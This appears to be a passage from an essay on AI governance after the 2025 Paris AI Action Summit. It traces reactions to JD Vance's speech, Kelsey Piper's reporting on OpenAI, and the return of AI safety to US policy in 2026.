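Kelsey Piper's column in the week of the summit, *Why Elon Musk offered to buy the OpenAI nonprofit* (2025), appeared in Vox on 14 February, three days after Vance spoke. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that human-level AI benefits everyone, and it wanted to become a for-profit company. Musk had offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and Sam Altman had immediately refused. Piper thought the purchase almost certainly wouldn't happen, but that the offer could still have large implications for "perhaps the most important company in artificial intelligence." For example, a serious offer makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that those assets are worth much less. The Week's *Musk vs. Altman* later summarised the column.

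Piper had made a similar choice the previous spring, when she reported on OpenAI's exit agreements while ministers met in Seoul. Both times she wrote about who controls the company that builds the technology. After a summit that ended without any requests to the companies, their control was a reasonable subject for a reporter looking for news about AI risk.

Piper also discussed Vance's speech in an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, recorded on 13 February and published on 20 March. *Kelsey Piper: A Reasonable Approach to AI* (2025) contrasts Vance in Paris with Kamala Harris in London in November 2023, who in the hosts' words had "advocated for pretty much the exact opposite." That is fair on regulation. But Harris, like Vance, had also urged her audience to think about something more immediate than extinction, in her case the people whom faulty algorithms were already hurting.

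The hosts' chapter list for the conversation with Piper includes the "reckless pace" of AI development, government oversight, protection for whistleblowers, bias in AI models, the race with China and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Jobs took up more than twelve minutes. The risk of superintelligence, Piper's main subject at Future Perfect, took up about three, making it one of the shortest segments, though several others relate to it.

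Her published work suggests she would partly agree with Vance. He warned that large AI companies may ask for rules out of self-interest, and her reporting on OpenAI is a good reason to distrust what such companies say about their motives. But her remedy was to let outsiders see more of what the companies do, while Vance concluded that governments should ask less of them.

They also differed on how fast the technology was moving. In *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, which Reason lists as background to the interview, Piper (2025) argued that AI progress had become harder for casual observers to see but had not slowed. The newest models scored so well on the standard tests that the tests no longer separated them, and many of the improvements were in specialised fields. Her main example was OpenAI's o3 model. If she was right, a minister in Paris who had used a chatbot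 in 2023 and again in 2025 could easily have concluded that the alarm at Bletchley was overdone, even as the models were becoming more capable.

### Failure or correction

People who feared catastrophic risk were furious about Paris. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called it "a real belly-flop," and Anthropic called it a missed opportunity. Transformer, which published *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, had obtained a draft of the summit's statement the week before and shown it to experts. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said its failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude." Transformer also complained that nobody at the summit discussed what a world with human-level AI should be like, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for that discussion days earlier. RUSI's *What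 Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* similarly charged that the summit had turned to "boosterism" instead of facing the possibility of such AI.

Others were pleased, some of them by Vance's optimism. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for defending "permissionless innovation," the principle that people should be free to build new things without first proving them safe. The opening letter of The Batch's *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek* enthusiastically welcomed the American focus on opportunity, though it also called for stamping out harmful uses.

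The second group wanted more regulation of present harms and thought that talk of extinction had hindered this. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argued that the real news was the end of safety as the reason for these meetings, and that journalists who wrote about innovation beating regulation had missed it. John Tasioulas and his colleagues at the Oxford institute called the move away from existential threats a "welcome shift," but the full title of their article calls the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

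That second reaction tests the argument, made around the time of Bletchley, that fear of extinction was distracting from action on bias and benefit errors. If that were true, action should have followed once the fear was off the agenda. Paris produced only a non-binding statement supporting inclusion and human rights, and the United States, home to the most powerful AI companies, refused to sign it. CSIS reported that civil society groups were disappointed too. One summit is limited evidence, but fear of extinction does not seem to have been the main obstacle to action.

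### Whether safety was finished

Events after Paris at first supported this view. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) reported that planned cuts to the federal workforce could end the American AI Safety Institute, because they applied to workers still on probation, and the institute was so new that most of its staff were probationary. The institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Fortune (2025) judged that believers in the fastest possible AI development had almost entirely displaced the people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden.

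In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford had warned against drawing a lasting conclusion. He pointed out that the consensus on AI had been different in each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to change again in 2026. Mowshowitz called Vance's speech "suicidal," but he also thought Vance was someone who changed his mind when the facts and the balance of power changed.

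The consensus did change, most sharply in Washington. The administration had repealed Biden's safety orders and threatened to sue states over their AI laws, but The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist who said it had since "pulled a 180" on oversight. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compared the new mood with Vance's Paris speech and with White House AI adviser David Sacks's earlier talk of a "doomer industrial complex." In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

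Techdirt called this more or less the plan that Biden's officials had worked out in 2023, done with less care. It also resembles the state-led testing of new models before release that the British chair had announced at Bletchley. A large difference is that the White House decided not to publish the framework. It briefed staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the contents, so they know how the government will judge their models but the public does not. Vance had warned in Paris about large companies shaping the rules to suit themselves, and a private briefing for the largest ones makes that harder to rule out.

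Discussion of AI safety spread well beyond Washington. The AI Safety Newsletter (2026) said AI safety had entered the political mainstream, in an issue that also covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In September, Hendrix (2026) wrote of "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety" in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, two weeks before the planned summit. In December, the British think tank Chatham House published the article "How the UK should push for safer AI."

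The summits did not return to the name "AI Safety Summit." The next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit, and in July the United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. MacCarthy was therefore right that safety was no longer the official reason for the summits. National governments brought it back instead, above all the United States, whose vice president had gone to Paris to talk about AI opportunity.
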